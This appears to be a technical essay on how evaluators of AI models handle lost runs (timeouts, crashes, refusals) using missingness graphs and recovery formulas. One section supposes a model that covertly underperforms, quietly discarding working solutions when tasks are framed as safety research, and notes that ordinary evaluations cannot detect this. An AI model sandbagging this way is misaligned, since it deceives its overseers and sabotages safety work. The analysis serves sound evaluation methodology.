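The same rule can distort a comparison between two conditions. Xun and colleagues also asked the questions that come with pictures a second time without the pictures, to see how much the models relied on them. GPT-5 family models sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was not there, which was sensible but counted as wrong. A model that guesses will be right some of the time, so one that leaves the answer empty scores lower without pictures and appears to depend on them more. The researchers ran a separate check that forced these models to guess, but kept their main scoring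 rule.

*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) likewise counts missing outputs as zero in its main results, but it also shows how much this choice can affect scores. The study tested 17 models on questions about language and literature, then on reworded versions of most of the questions. In the reworded test, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning gave no readable answer to 757 of 2,131 prompts (35.5%). With those counted as zero, it scored 19.3%, while its sibling Ministral 3 14B Instruct scored 27.9%. With missing answers excluded, on the 199 questions for which Reasoning had at least one usable answer, Reasoning scored 29.8% and Instruct 28.3%.

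The better choice depends on what went wrong. The failed records contained token identifiers, the numbers that stand for pieces of text inside a language model, but no readable answer. These records are results if the model was producing nonsense, but they are missing values if the surrounding software failed to turn a good answer into text, at least for anyone interested in how well the model analyses language.

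For the original questions, Foster and colleagues also recalculated the scores using only questions that all 17 models had answered with some text. No score moved by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight places stayed the same. One drawback they note is that a model loses credit for a good answer whenever another model left that question blank.

Other evaluators separate failures of the agent from failures of the test setup. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) tested agents that hand parts of a task to subagents and keep working as the reports come in. If an agent uses up its budget of 100 responses or 2,400 seconds, the researchers score the work it has done. If a documented infrastructure fault makes a run impossible to score, they repeat it with the same task, model and settings. They never rerun a task because of a low score, pick the best of several valid attempts, or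 count a missing score as zero. For timeouts and outages, this matches the middle column of the table, ability within the limits.

Zeng and colleagues' main score measures how well an agent responds to a particular report from a subagent. Sometimes the agent ends its run before the report arrives, so there is no response to grade. This case is neither a result nor a missing value. Clinical trials have a similar case when a patient dies before their blood pressure is measured, and E9(R1) distinguishes values that do not exist from missing ones. Zeng and colleagues score the runs that end early as zero, and acknowledge that this mixes early stopping with bad responses. The zeros may partly explain why average scores were as low as 8.6 out of 100 for duplicate reports.

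*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* also repeats a run if the simulated world around the agent failed. It does not repeat a run if the graders could not reach a verdict, and that run stays unmeasured. An agent that gives up early counts as a failure because it hands the work back to its user. The study scores each agent on whether it completes errands and on whether it respects the user's wishes. A mistake by the simulated user removes a run only from the score that the mistake could have affected. One run can therefore be a result for one target and missing for the other, as one would expect if missingness depends on the target.

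O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, keeps both timeouts and fatal errors in the denominator. In this design, the model writes the program that controls each of its next steps, in a new programming language that it has to learn from the prompt. O'Connor wanted to know whether existing models could do this, so a run that fails because the model wrote a faulty program is a result. O'Connor plots the error rate next to the success rate. One of the 32 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Lite was dropped for every model because its container would not build.

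Even strict rules commonly allow a broken task to be left out for all models. Xun and colleagues excluded 93 exam questions that the Japanese health ministry had withdrawn or for which it had published no single usable answer. Such exclusions narrow the range of tasks the score describes, but they can't favour a model by dropping only its rivals' runs.

### How Inspect's settings change the denominator

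A software setting often determines whether a lost run counts as a missing value or a result, sometimes without anyone having considered what the evaluation is meant to measure. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, has separate settings for errors, refusals and limits.

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error in any run. The log keeps the finished runs, and the evaluator can later repeat only those that failed. This is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from publishing a score with unnoticed gaps. With the `fail_on_error` setting, the evaluator can instead tolerate any number of errors, a fixed number, or a fixed share of all runs. Inspect then leaves the failed runs without a score and displays a warning.

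Suppose an evaluation has 100 runs. The agent succeeds in 54 and fails in 26. It hits the time limit in 5 and the provider's filter in 10, and produces nothing in any of these 15 runs. The remaining 5 crash.

| Setting | What Inspect does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Stops at the first crash | None yet |
| Tolerate errors in up to 10% of runs | Drops the 5 crashes | 54/95 = 56.8% |
| The same, with refusals treated as errors | Finds 15 errors and fails the evaluation | None yet |
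| Tolerate any number of errors, with refusals treated as errors | Drops the crashes and refusals | 54/85 = 63.5% |
| Score runs that end in an error | Grades the crashed runs on their unfinished work, here as failures | 54/100 = 54.0% |
| Retry each crashed run once; here all 5 finish and 3 succeed | Uses the new scores | 57/100 = 57.0% |

The scores range from 54.0% to 63.5%, and each is right for some target. If the target is usefulness as deployed, 54.0% is correct if the agent caused the crashes and slightly too low if the host did. The 63.5% could be a fair estimate of ability within the limits if the 15 dropped runs would have succeeded as often as the others.

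The setting in the fifth row, `score_on_error`, is for evaluations in which a crash is evidence about the agent. UK AISI gives the example of an agent that crashes after doing part of its task. Inspect grades such a run only once any permitted retries have failed, and records both the error and the score, so an analyst can separate crashes from ordinary failures. The grading code must be able to handle unfinished work. If it fails too, the run has no score and is not counted in the denominator.

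Inspect treats reaching a time limit as an early end to the run, not as an error, so none of the settings in the table removes a timeout from the denominator. An evaluator who wants to measure how often a model succeeds given ample time has to find the timeouts in the log and mark them as missing by hand.

Whether a timeout is a missing value can also depend on how the limit measures time. Inspect's `time_limit` measures elapsed time, including time the run spends waiting for the provider to accept a request. Its `working_limit` subtracts most of this waiting. Under an elapsed limit of one hour, a run that waited 20 minutes for a busy provider had only 40 minutes to work. If the target is success within an hour of work, that run's outcome is a missing value, not a failure. UK AISI warns that `working_limit` may not count some of the work an agent does, so a run may last much longer than the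 limit, and recommends setting both limits.

If the evaluation process is interrupted, Inspect by default repeats the runs that were in progress. UK AISI describes how this can lead to an endless loop with agents, where a few runs hang, someone kills the process, and the same runs hang again when Inspect repeats them. The evaluator can break the loop by recording those runs as errors. Inspect then marks the log as a success if every expected run has reached a final state, even if some runs have no score. The runs recorded as errors are unlikely to be a random sample, since the same ones hang each time. An optional cap prevents the evaluator from closing a log this way when too many runs were in progress, for example after a provider outage.

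### Official guidance

Official guidance leaves most of these decisions to the evaluator. In its July 2026 document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators document any problem they find, judge whether to repeat the affected part of the evaluation, and record what they did. The document sets no rule for whether to score an error or a refusal as zero, exclude it or retry it.

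The Network's advice on refusals is useful because it starts from the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators should record whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and justify the choice by what they want to find out. Evaluators who want to find the upper limit of a model's capability may need to reword prompts to reduce refusals, and should do this using tasks that don't count towards the final score. The Network also says that there is no robust method for avoiding unintended refusals, and suggests looking for them in the logs by reading transcripts or searching for typical phrases.

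The document excludes evaluations of agents, where timeouts and crashes cause the most trouble, and refers readers to other sources, including AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft in January 2026, calls the draft's practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary. The draft starts with defining an evaluation's objectives, then covers running it and reporting the results. Choosing a target quantity belongs in the first step, before anyone has seen which runs are lost.

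### Poor work that looks like an ordinary failure

All of these rules depend on someone noticing that a run went wrong. A model that quietly does worse work than it could would give no sign that anything was wrong. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 coding tasks, but when the prompt describes the same tasks as safety research, it discards some working solutions without saying so and solves only 40.

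Each of these runs finishes and is graded, so R = 1 throughout. The loss rate does not rise, there are no lost runs to drop or repeat, and correcting for missing runs leaves the score unchanged. The recorded 40% is wrong as a measure of underlying ability, which statisticians would call measurement error rather than missing data. It is accurate as a measure of how much safety research the model gets done when someone asks for it.

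An open refusal would be easier to handle because it would appear in the log, and an evaluator interested in ability could treat the run as missing. Detecting a covert refusal would require comparing the model's results under two descriptions of the same work, which an ordinary evaluation does not include.

Faults in the test setup can go unnoticed in the same way. When Zeng and colleagues had people check 405 randomly chosen runs, the reviewers disagreed with the automatic grader on 3.4% of the graded items, and infrastructure failures caused every disagreement. The affected runs already had scores and seemed to need no attention, so the faults were found only because of this check. The researchers then repaired the faults and repeated those runs.

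## How is a missingness graph drawn for an evaluation log?

After choosing a target quantity and finding which scores are missing, an evaluator writes down why they are missing. A missingness graph represents the stated reasons with variables and arrows, so that other people can check what those reasons imply. *Using causal diagrams to guide analysis in missing data problems* (Daniel, Kenward and colleagues, 2012) added an indicator for whether a person's record is complete to the diagrams that epidemiologists draw to study the effect of an exposure. *Graphical Models for Inference with Missing Data* (Mohan, Pearl and Tian, 2013) gave each incomplete variable its own indicator and introduced the name "missingness graph". The review by Mohan and Pearl collects the main results.

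As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a missingness graph for an AI evaluation log. The closest work is *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), which simulates MCAR, MAR and MNAR gaps in a table of models and test questions to test how well a statistical method handles them. It gives safety refusals as an example of MCAR, and questions that trigger a model's safety mechanisms as an example of MNAR. The same refusals can't be both, so anyone drawing a graph would have to choose by deciding which variables have an arrow to the refusal.

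### Arrows, common causes and colliders

A causal diagram consists of variables and arrows. An arrow from A to B means that A may directly affect B. The effect can be any size, including zero, so drawing an arrow assumes very little. Daniel and colleagues point out that the assumptions come from omitting arrows, because a missing arrow rules out any direct effect. The arrows can't form a loop. If two variables in the diagram have a common cause, that cause must appear too, even if nobody recorded it.

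Two variables can be associated without either affecting the other. Suppose a difficult task makes an agent both more likely to fail and more likely to time out:

failure ← difficulty → timeout

If task difficulty makes both timeouts and failures more likely, the two are associated across the whole test. If difficulty is their only link, the association disappears among tasks of equal difficulty. Holding the middle variable of a chain fixed also removes the association between its ends. For example, if difficulty affects timeouts only by making runs longer, then among runs that need the same amount of time, difficulty gives no further information about timeouts.

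A collider is a variable at which two arrows meet, and holding it fixed can create an association between its causes instead of removing one. Daniel and colleagues give the example of a school that uses both sporting and academic ability as entry criteria. Even if the two abilities are unrelated in the population, they will be negatively correlated within the school, because a pupil who is weak academically probably got in through sport. Looking only at people who wear the school's uniform, which is an effect of getting in, would also create this correlation.

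Witte, Foraita and Didelez (2021), in *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data*, give the general rule, known as d-separation. A path is any sequence of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. With a set of variables Z held fixed, a path is open if it meets two conditions:

- Z contains none of the path's non-colliders.
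- For every collider on the path, Z contains either the collider or something that it affects, directly or through other variables.

Otherwise the path is closed. If every path between two variables Y and R is closed, they are conditionally independent given Z, written $Y \perp R \mid Z$. This means that once Z is known, learning one variable doesn't help predict the other. The independence holds in any data that the diagram could produce. Variables connected by open paths can also be conditionally independent, because the effects of two open paths can happen to cancel out.

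### The true outcome, the indicator and the recorded score

Three variables describe the score of each run. Y is the true outcome, the score that the run would have had under the target quantity. R is the missingness indicator. Y* is what the log contains:

$$Y^* = \begin{cases} Y & \text{if } R = 1 \\ \text{blank} & \text{if } R = 0 \end{cases}$$

Mohan and colleagues think of R as a switch that determines whether the true value appears in the log. They use 1 for a missing value and 0 for a recorded one, while Witte and colleagues use the coding given here.

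By this definition, every missingness graph contains the arrows Y → Y* ← R. Y* is a collider, so the path through it is closed unless someone selects runs by their recorded score or by something calculated from it. Whether the losses do any harm depends on the other paths between Y and R. If scores are the only thing missing from the log, Rubin's three classes become conditions that a reader can check by looking at the graph:

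| Class | Condition on the graph |
|---|---|
| MCAR | No other variable has an arrow to R |
| MAR | Some variables have arrows to R, but holding the recorded variables fixed closes every path between Y and R |
| MNAR | At least one path between Y and R stays open when the recorded variables are held fixed |

If a log has other gaps, such as missing token counts, Rubin's original definition of MAR has no exact counterpart in a graph. Witte and colleagues explain that the definition allows the causes of a gap to differ between records, depending on which other values are present.

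### From log fields to variables

Most of the variables in the graph correspond to fields that evaluation software already logs.

| Log field | Role in the graph |
|---|---|
| Model | Can affect both Y and R |
| Condition | Can affect both Y and R |
| Task | Can affect both Y and R |
| Stratum | A recorded feature of the task, such as its subject or difficulty rating |
| Attempt number | Gives each attempt its own variables: Y₁ and R₁, Y₂ and R₂ |
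| Stop reason | Determines R, once the evaluator has chosen a target quantity |
| Tokens and time used | Effects of how the run went, incomplete for lost runs |
| Recorded score | Y* |

The log needs a row for every planned run, including those that produced nothing. *What Does an Evaluation License?* (2026), a census of results in Inspect's library of evaluations, describes a 78-task test that Gemini did not finish. The partial result is neither a zero nor a score on all 78 tasks, and the paper recommends a table of individual tasks that marks the unfinished ones. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of agents on biological data, counts crashed runs as failures but also flags them as missing, so an analyst who prefers another rule can still set R to 0 for them. Runs that exceed the 100-step limit are not flagged this way, and the analyst would have to find them from their step counts.

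Each run has to be identified by its condition as well as its trial number. *The Organization of Inference* (2026) planned 720 runs with a limit of 12,000 tokens and obtained 719 scores. The record of the missing run gives its task, model, experimental group, repetition number, token limit and final error. But the trial numbering ignored the token limit, so a scored run with a limit of 24,000 tokens had the same number. Anyone who matched records by trial number alone could have given the missing run that score. The researchers corrected the matching rule to use both trial number and token limit.

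If the log records only "error", an analyst has to work out the stop reason from the transcript. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists signs of trouble in the agent's environment, such as connection timeouts, "permission denied" messages, missing packages and cut-off tool output. These are good clues, but the agent can also cause such errors. The missing run in *The Organization of Inference* ended because the agent kept requesting a search tool that it was not allowed to use while planning, and the software rejected the request. Since the agent's behaviour led to the error, the graph needs an arrow from that behaviour to R.

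Runs can't be stratified by stop reason, because every run that ended in a host failure, for example, is missing its score, so that stratum would contain no scores to learn from. Token and time totals for a lost run measure what it had used when it stopped, rather than what it would have needed to finish. A measurement taken at the same early point in every run, such as tokens used in the first five requests, is safer.

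The log alone does not show which arrows to draw, so the evaluator also needs knowledge of the subject. Lee, Carlin and colleagues advise considering each possible arrow in turn and including it if in doubt (*Assumptions and analysis planning in studies with missing data in multiple variables*, 2023). They also merge variables that play the same role, which keeps the graph readable. An evaluator could merge twenty prompt settings into a single "condition" variable if all of them can affect the same variables. If doubts remain about an important arrow, Lee and colleagues repeat the analysis with another plausible graph and report both results.

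### Five graphs for lost runs

The simplest graph describes a host machine that fails for reasons unrelated to the evaluation. Difficulty has an arrow to Y and nothing has an arrow to R, so the losses are MCAR. Network faults may look just as random but not fit this graph. *GraphInstruct* (2026), which tested how well models generate networks of nodes and links, lost 74 of 180,000 answers to provider timeouts. Sixty of these came from GPT-4o mini under two of the prompts. This suggests arrows from the model and the prompt to R, and since both can also affect Y, the losses are at best MAR. They hardly affect the results here because only 0.04% of answers are missing.

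For timeouts, suppose the target is success with ample time and the log includes a difficulty rating:

Y ← difficulty rating → R

Holding the rating fixed closes the path, so the losses are MAR. Model A in the first worked example lost 10 easy runs and 100 hard ones, which fits this graph. The graph assumes that among tasks with the same rating, nothing that slows a run also makes it more likely to fail. This assumption is doubtful for agents, because an agent that keeps repeating the same mistake is both slow and likely to fail.

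The rating must also come from a source other than the scores under analysis. If an evaluator rates tasks by how often the same model was recorded as solving them, the rating is an effect of Y*, and holding it fixed opens the path Y → Y* ← R. *DISCERN* (2026), a test of whether agents can work like scientists, avoids this in its analysis of Claude Fable 5's refusals by using the average score of eight other models to rate each task.

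The third graph describes a run that exceeds its memory limit because of the agent's strategy, where the target is success with ample memory:

Y ← strategy → R

Anthropic's statistics task, where some models ran out of memory while installing large packages, fits this graph. If the log doesn't record strategy, the path stays open and the losses are MNAR, however many runs the evaluator makes. An analyst could close the path by reading the transcripts, which usually exist up to the crash, and recording for every run whether the agent installed the packages. The losses would then be MAR, if strategy is the only link between the crash and the outcome.

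A refusal can depend on the topic of the task and on the provider's policy:

Y ← topic → R ← policy

The topic affects Y because some subjects are harder than others. The policy affects whether a filter blocks the run but has no arrow to Y, because changing a filter does not change what the model could have done. Holding the topic fixed therefore closes the only path between Y and whether a filter blocks the run. An analysis that pools several models must also hold the model fixed, because the model affects Y and policies differ between providers.

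*DISCERN* found that refusals varied by task family, which fits an arrow from topic to R. Claude Fable 5 refused every task in 12 of 32 families, none in 16 and some in 4. It refused all ten tasks in one protein family and none of the four in a genetics family. There may also be other arrows, such as one from difficulty to R. The refused tasks were slightly harder than the answered ones according to ratings from the other eight models, at 0.309 against 0.262 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.47), but as the paper warns, this does not establish MAR. The test could have missed a real difference, and refusals could depend on something other than difficulty. For example, a filter that reacts to the model's progress would make the losses MNAR.

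The last graph contains two attempts at the same task, whose difficulty nobody has rated. Difficulty has arrows to Y₁, R₁, Y₂ and R₂. The path Y₁ ← difficulty → R₁ is open, and so is the same path for the second attempt. The log records which task each run belongs to, and both attempts at a task share its difficulty, so holding the task fixed would solve the problem if each task had many attempts. With only two, some tasks lose both and have no score, and these tend to be the hard ones. The evaluator then has to treat difficulty as unrecorded and the losses as MNAR. The second attempt is still useful. Because the path R₁ ← difficulty → Y₂ is open, losing the first attempt predicts a worse result on the second, and the evaluator can check for this pattern in the log.

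### Can a lost run have a true outcome?

The usual graph for self-censoring has an arrow from Y to R. This arrow makes sense for the school survey, because a pupil's obesity exists before the pupil leaves the question blank. It seems odd for an evaluation, because a run that crashes never gets a score that could have caused the crash.

*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) defines a true value as the value we would have observed if R had been set to 1. Y is what the run would have scored if it had not been lost. The evaluator still has to specify what would have prevented the loss, such as a larger memory limit or no filter. A model's output is also partly random, so a crashed run could have continued in several ways. For an average score, it is enough that the run had some probability of success when it stopped, and Y can stand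 for the result of one possible continuation.

The arrow from Y to R is shorthand for the state the run was in before it stopped. Being stuck, for example, makes an agent more likely both to crash and to fail. Drawing that state explicitly gives

Y ← state of the run → R

and no score has to cause anything. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"*, take a related view of the arrow. They treat the true value as an unobserved common cause of R and the recorded value.

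With either drawing, the losses are MNAR if the log does not record the state. The drawing with the state is more useful because it helps an evaluator decide what to record, such as whether the agent had been repeating the same command. A few such measurements may still leave some paths open. Nabi and colleagues admit in their reply that realistic models would usually include unobserved common causes that make recovery impossible. That seems likely for agents, because their runs can go wrong in many ways that nobody thought to log.

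### When the condition affects which runs survive

Random assignment normally makes a comparison between two conditions fair, because nothing about a run can influence which condition it gets. Dropping runs can undo this. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 200 runs to an old version of a harness and 200 to a new one. The new version itself uses more memory but doesn't affect the agent's work. In half of the runs, the agent chooses a light strategy that succeeds 80% of the time, and in the other half it chooses a heavy one that succeeds 40% of the time. Under the new version, three-quarters of the heavy runs exceed the memory limit, regardless of whether they would have succeeded.

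| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Light strategy: successes / scored / started | 80 / 100 / 100 | 80 / 100 / 100 |
| Heavy strategy: successes / scored / started | 40 / 100 / 100 | 10 / 25 / 100 |
| Complete-case score | 120/200 = 60% | 90/125 = 72% |
| True success rate with ample memory | 60% | 60% |

The new version appears to be 12 points better, although it does nothing except crash more often. The graph shows why:

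version → R ← strategy → Y

R is a collider on this path. Over all 400 runs the path is closed, and the version has no association with success. Comparing only the kept runs holds R fixed at 1, which opens the path. Among these runs, the new version is associated with the light strategy, which is associated with success. Scoring the lost runs as zero would reverse the direction of the error, putting the new version at 45%.

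Dropping runs would not bias this comparison if the new version lost the same share of light and heavy runs, because the graph would then have no arrow from strategy to R. If the evaluator has recorded the strategy, comparing the versions within each strategy also gives the right answer, which is 80% for both versions under one strategy and 40% for both under the other. Daniel and colleagues recommend the same remedy when an exposure and another recorded variable both affect whether a person's record is complete.

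Comparisons between models can have the same problem. If every model attempts every task, model and topic are unrelated in the full set of runs, but they become related among the kept runs if one model's filter blocks mostly biology tasks.

### No arrows from R to the true outcomes

In a missingness graph, R may affect recorded values and other missingness indicators, but not substantive variables such as a run's true outcome or a task's difficulty. According to Nabi and colleagues, this is because true values cause recorded values, never the reverse. They also assume in their notation that each run has a single true outcome that doesn't depend on whether other runs are recorded.

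This still allows many ordinary decisions. Nabi and Bhattacharya (2022), in *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models*, give the example of a doctor whose decision to test for bronchitis depends on whether the patient's smoking status is recorded and, if so, what it is. Similarly, an evaluator might skip the second attempt at a task after the first one crashed or scored zero. In either case, the evaluator's decision affects R₂ but not Y₂, the result that the second attempt would have had.

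Retries in a used environment break the rule. If the first attempt crashes and the second starts in the same container, that container may still hold half-finished code or a disk full of temporary files. Losing the first attempt then changes what the second can achieve, so there is an arrow from R₁ to Y₂. The second attempt has two possible true outcomes, one after a crash and one with a clean start, and the log can never contain both. An agent that learns from earlier runs can cause the same problem, because it may miss a lesson from a lost run that would have helped on later tasks.

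Srinivasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023), in *Graphical Models of Entangled Missingness*, distinguish three ways in which records can depend on each other:

| Type of dependence | Example in an evaluation | Do existing missingness graphs cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcomes are related | Two attempts share a task's difficulty | Yes |
| One run's variables affect whether another run is recorded | A run that sends many requests uses up a shared rate limit, and another run fails | Yes |
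| Whether one run is recorded affects another run's outcome | A crashed run leaves files behind for the retry | No, each outcome needs several versions |

They illustrate the last type with two neighbours, Anne and Bob, who enrol in a fitness programme. If Bob drops out, his result is missing, and Anne does worse than she would have with him as her training partner.

A shared rate limit can produce both of the last two types. A run that sends many requests may cause another run to fail, which existing graphs allow. But when a run crashes, it stops sending requests, and the remaining runs get faster answers. If those runs have a limit on elapsed time, some that would have run out of time will succeed, so R for the crashed run affects Y for the others. Counting only working time toward the limit, and not time spent waiting for the provider, removes most of this effect.

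Preventing these arrows is usually easier than analysing them. An evaluator can start every retry in a fresh container and give each run its own share of the rate limit. If runs must share resources, the evaluator can follow Srinivasan and colleagues and treat each group of interacting runs as a single unit, assuming that the groups do not affect one another. An evaluation with 1,000 runs in groups of 50 would then have only 20 independent units.

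## When can the true score be recovered from the surviving runs?

A missingness graph determines whether the true score can be calculated from the log. Mohan and Pearl call a quantity recoverable under a graph if some procedure gives a consistent estimate of it from any incomplete data that the graph could produce. Their definition covers only data in which every combination of values has some chance of reaching the log. If a score is not recoverable, no method can reliably estimate it, however many runs the evaluator makes.

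Whether a quantity can be recovered depends on the quantity and the graph. Under one graph, an evaluator may be able to recover a comparison between two models but not either model's success rate. Two graphs can fit the same log equally well even though only one allows recovery. Mohan and Pearl conclude that no algorithm can tell from the data alone whether a quantity is recoverable, so the evaluator has to assume a graph first.

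### When difficulty explains the losses

In the timeout graph, a task's difficulty rating affects both whether a run succeeds and whether it finishes in time, and nothing else links the two. Let S be the stratum, here easy or hard. Mohan and Pearl's method for MAR losses then takes three lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
P(Y) &= \sum_s P(Y \mid S=s)\,P(S=s) \\
&= \sum_s P(Y \mid S=s,\, R=1)\,P(S=s) \\
&= \sum_s P(Y^* \mid S=s,\, R=1)\,P(S=s)
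\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is true of any data, because the overall success rate is the average of the stratum rates, weighted by stratum size. The second line uses the graph. Holding the rating fixed closes the only path between Y and R, so within a stratum the kept runs succeed at the same rate as all the runs. The third line replaces the true outcome with the recorded score, since the two are equal when R = 1.

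An evaluator can calculate both factors in the last line from the log. The first is the success rate of the kept runs in a stratum, and the second is that stratum's share of all the runs that were started, including the lost ones. Using each stratum's share of the kept runs instead would give the complete-case score again.

For the two models in the first worked example, the formula gives:

$$
\text{A: } \tfrac{171}{190}\cdot\tfrac{200}{400} + \tfrac{30}{100}\cdot\tfrac{200}{400} = 0.45 + 0.15 = 60\%
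$$

$$
\text{B: } \tfrac{171}{190}\cdot\tfrac{200}{400} + \tfrac{57}{190}\cdot\tfrac{200}{400} = 0.45 + 0.15 = 60\%
$$

Equal weighting produced the same tie. The weights are equal only because the evaluator started as many hard runs as easy ones. With 300 easy runs and 100 hard ones, the weights would be 0.75 for easy and 0.25 for hard.

Two common estimators reach the same answer. Inverse probability weighting weights each kept run by one divided by its chance of being kept. Each of A's kept easy runs then counts as 200/190, or about 1.05 runs, and each kept hard run counts as two. The weighted successes total 180 + 60, or 240 out of 400. Multiple imputation fills in each missing result with a random draw based on similar runs, repeats this several times and averages the results. On average it would add 9 successes for A's lost easy runs and 30 for its lost hard runs, which again brings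 the total to 240.

Both methods correct only for the variables the analyst gives them. *MIRROR* (2026), a test of how well language models judge their own abilities, lost 28% of the values in parts of one experiment to failed calls. Its main result, the fall in a failure measure between two conditions, was 72.9% both in the complete cases and after reweighting, but 55.5% with missing answers counted as incorrect.

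The agreement between the first two figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because both would be wrong if the missing answers differed from the recorded ones in a way that the weights did not capture. *MIRROR* also gives a range of 12.3% to 77.8%, which allows for moderate MNAR losses.

### When each loss depends on the other score

With some MNAR losses, the true score can still be recovered. Suppose an evaluator runs every task under two conditions, with and without a search tool, and uses a model to grade the outputs. When the grader assesses one output, it also receives the other for comparison. If the comparison output is wrong, the grader more often returns a verdict that the software can't read.

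Verdicts go missing unevenly in practice. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested models as graders, found that one grader declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none on identical prompts. The confused grader here is an invented example, chosen because its graph is simple.

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the true scores under the two conditions. The graph has two arrows into the missingness indicators:

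Y₁ → R₂ and Y₂ → R₁

The two scores are associated because they belong to the same task. No arrow connects R₁ and R₂, and neither score affects its own indicator. The losses are MNAR because Y₁ is associated with R₁ through Y₂, which is sometimes missing too. Stratifying doesn't help, because the evaluator would need to hold each score fixed to recover the other.

Mohan and Pearl get out of this deadlock by working out how likely it is that both scores survive. By the ordinary rules of probability, the share of tasks that have a given pair of scores and also have both scores recorded is

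$$
P(Y_1, Y_2, R_1{=}1, R_2{=}1) = P(Y_1, Y_2)\; P(R_1{=}1, R_2{=}1 \mid Y_1, Y_2)
$$

The graph lets us split the last factor in two, because R₁ depends only on Y₂, and R₂ only on Y₁:

$$
P(R_1{=}1, R_2{=}1 \mid Y_1, Y_2) = P(R_1{=}1 \mid Y_2)\; P(R_2{=}1 \mid Y_1)
$$

These two rates refer to true scores, some of which are missing. But once Y₂ is fixed, R₁ is also independent of R₂. The first rate is therefore the same among tasks that have a recorded score under condition 2, where the log shows Y₂. The same argument works for the second rate. Dividing by both gives the ratio formula:

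$$
P(Y_1, Y_2) = \frac{P(R_1{=}1, R_2{=}1)\; P(Y_1^*, Y_2^* \mid R_1{=}1, R_2{=}1)}{P(R_1{=}1 \mid Y_2^*, R_2{=}1)\; P(R_2{=}1 \mid Y_1^*, R_1{=}1)}
$$

Each factor is a proportion that an evaluator can count:

| Factor | What to count in the log |
|---|---|
| $P(R_1{=}1, R_2{=}1)$ | The share of all tasks that have both scores |
| $P(Y_1^*, Y_2^* \mid R_1{=}1, R_2{=}1)$ | Among those tasks, the share with a given pair of scores, such as success then failure |
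| $P(R_1{=}1 \mid Y_2^*, R_2{=}1)$ | Among tasks with a given recorded score under condition 2, the share that also have a score under condition 1 |
| $P(R_2{=}1 \mid Y_1^*, R_1{=}1)$ | Among tasks with a given recorded score under condition 1, the share that also have a score under condition 2 |

Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and the true success rates are 60% under condition 1 and 50% under condition 2. The log has both scores for 464 tasks, only the condition 1 score for 236, only the condition 2 score for 176, and neither for 124.

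The evaluator starts with the two rates in the denominator. Condition 2 has 360 recorded successes, and 324 of those tasks (90%) also have a score under condition 1. It has 280 recorded failures, of which 140 (50%) do. In the other direction, 368 of 460 recorded successes under condition 1 (80%) have a score under condition 2, as do 96 of 240 recorded failures (40%). Dividing the number of tasks with both scores by the chance that both survive gives the original numbers:

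| Condition 1, condition 2 | Tasks with both scores | Chance that both survive | Estimated number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 288 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 400 |
| Success, failure | 80 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 200 |
| Failure, success | 36 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 100 |
| Failure, failure | 60 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 300 |

The estimated success rates are 60% (600/1,000) and 50% (500/1,000), and both are correct. Using only the tasks with both scores would have given 79.3% and 69.8%. Using every recorded score under each condition would have given 65.7% and 56.3%, which are closer but still too high.

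The analyst has to estimate both rates from the original log. Nabi and colleagues call this intervening on the indicators in parallel. Correcting for one condition first and then the other doesn't work, because the first correction uses only tasks with a recorded score under the other condition. This excludes the tasks that lost that score, which are needed to estimate the second rate.

Standard imputation software can fail on such data because it usually assumes MAR. In *Multiple Imputation Guided by Full Law and Target Law Identifiability*, Karvanen and Tikka (2024) simulated crossed losses in two variables with standard deviations of 1 and 1.41. Ordinary multiple imputation overestimated the variables' averages by 0.22 and 0.29. The bias disappeared when the imputation model also used the missingness indicators as predictors. Most software includes these indicators only if the analyst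 asks.

### How fragile the crossed case is

Adding an arrow from R₂ to R₁ can make recovery impossible. This arrow is needed if, for example, the grader assesses condition 2 first and an unreadable verdict there makes an unreadable verdict under condition 1 more likely. Guo and Nabi (2026), in *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data*, use the same graph as an example of selection bias that no reweighting can avoid.

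The extra arrow creates more unknowns than the log can determine. With pass/fail scores, tasks in the log fall into nine kinds: four with both scores, two with only the first, two with only the second and one with neither. The nine shares add up to one, so only eight are independent. The crossed graph has seven unknowns, three for the joint distribution of the scores and two for each loss rate. With the extra arrow, the loss rate under condition 1 can take four values instead of two, which brings the total to nine unknowns.

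The crossed graph may also be unrealistic. In it, the other condition's score can affect whether a score is lost, but nothing else related to the lost score can. Nabi and colleagues, in their 2025 reply to critics, ask why anyone should believe this, and whether such models aim at "identification for identification's sake". In the grading example, a badly written output may confuse the grader whatever it is compared with, and badly written outputs are probably wrong more often. If so, the ratio formula would give the wrong answer.

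### When a run's own outcome affects its loss

Suppose instead that model A loses 10 of the 60 hard runs that would have succeeded and 90 of the 140 that would have failed. The easy runs are unchanged.

| Model A's hard runs | Would have succeeded | Would have failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Lost | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Kept | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The stratified formula now gives half of 90% plus half of 50%, or 70%, although the true score is still 60%. Inverse probability weighting by stratum and imputation based on the kept runs in each stratum also give 70%.

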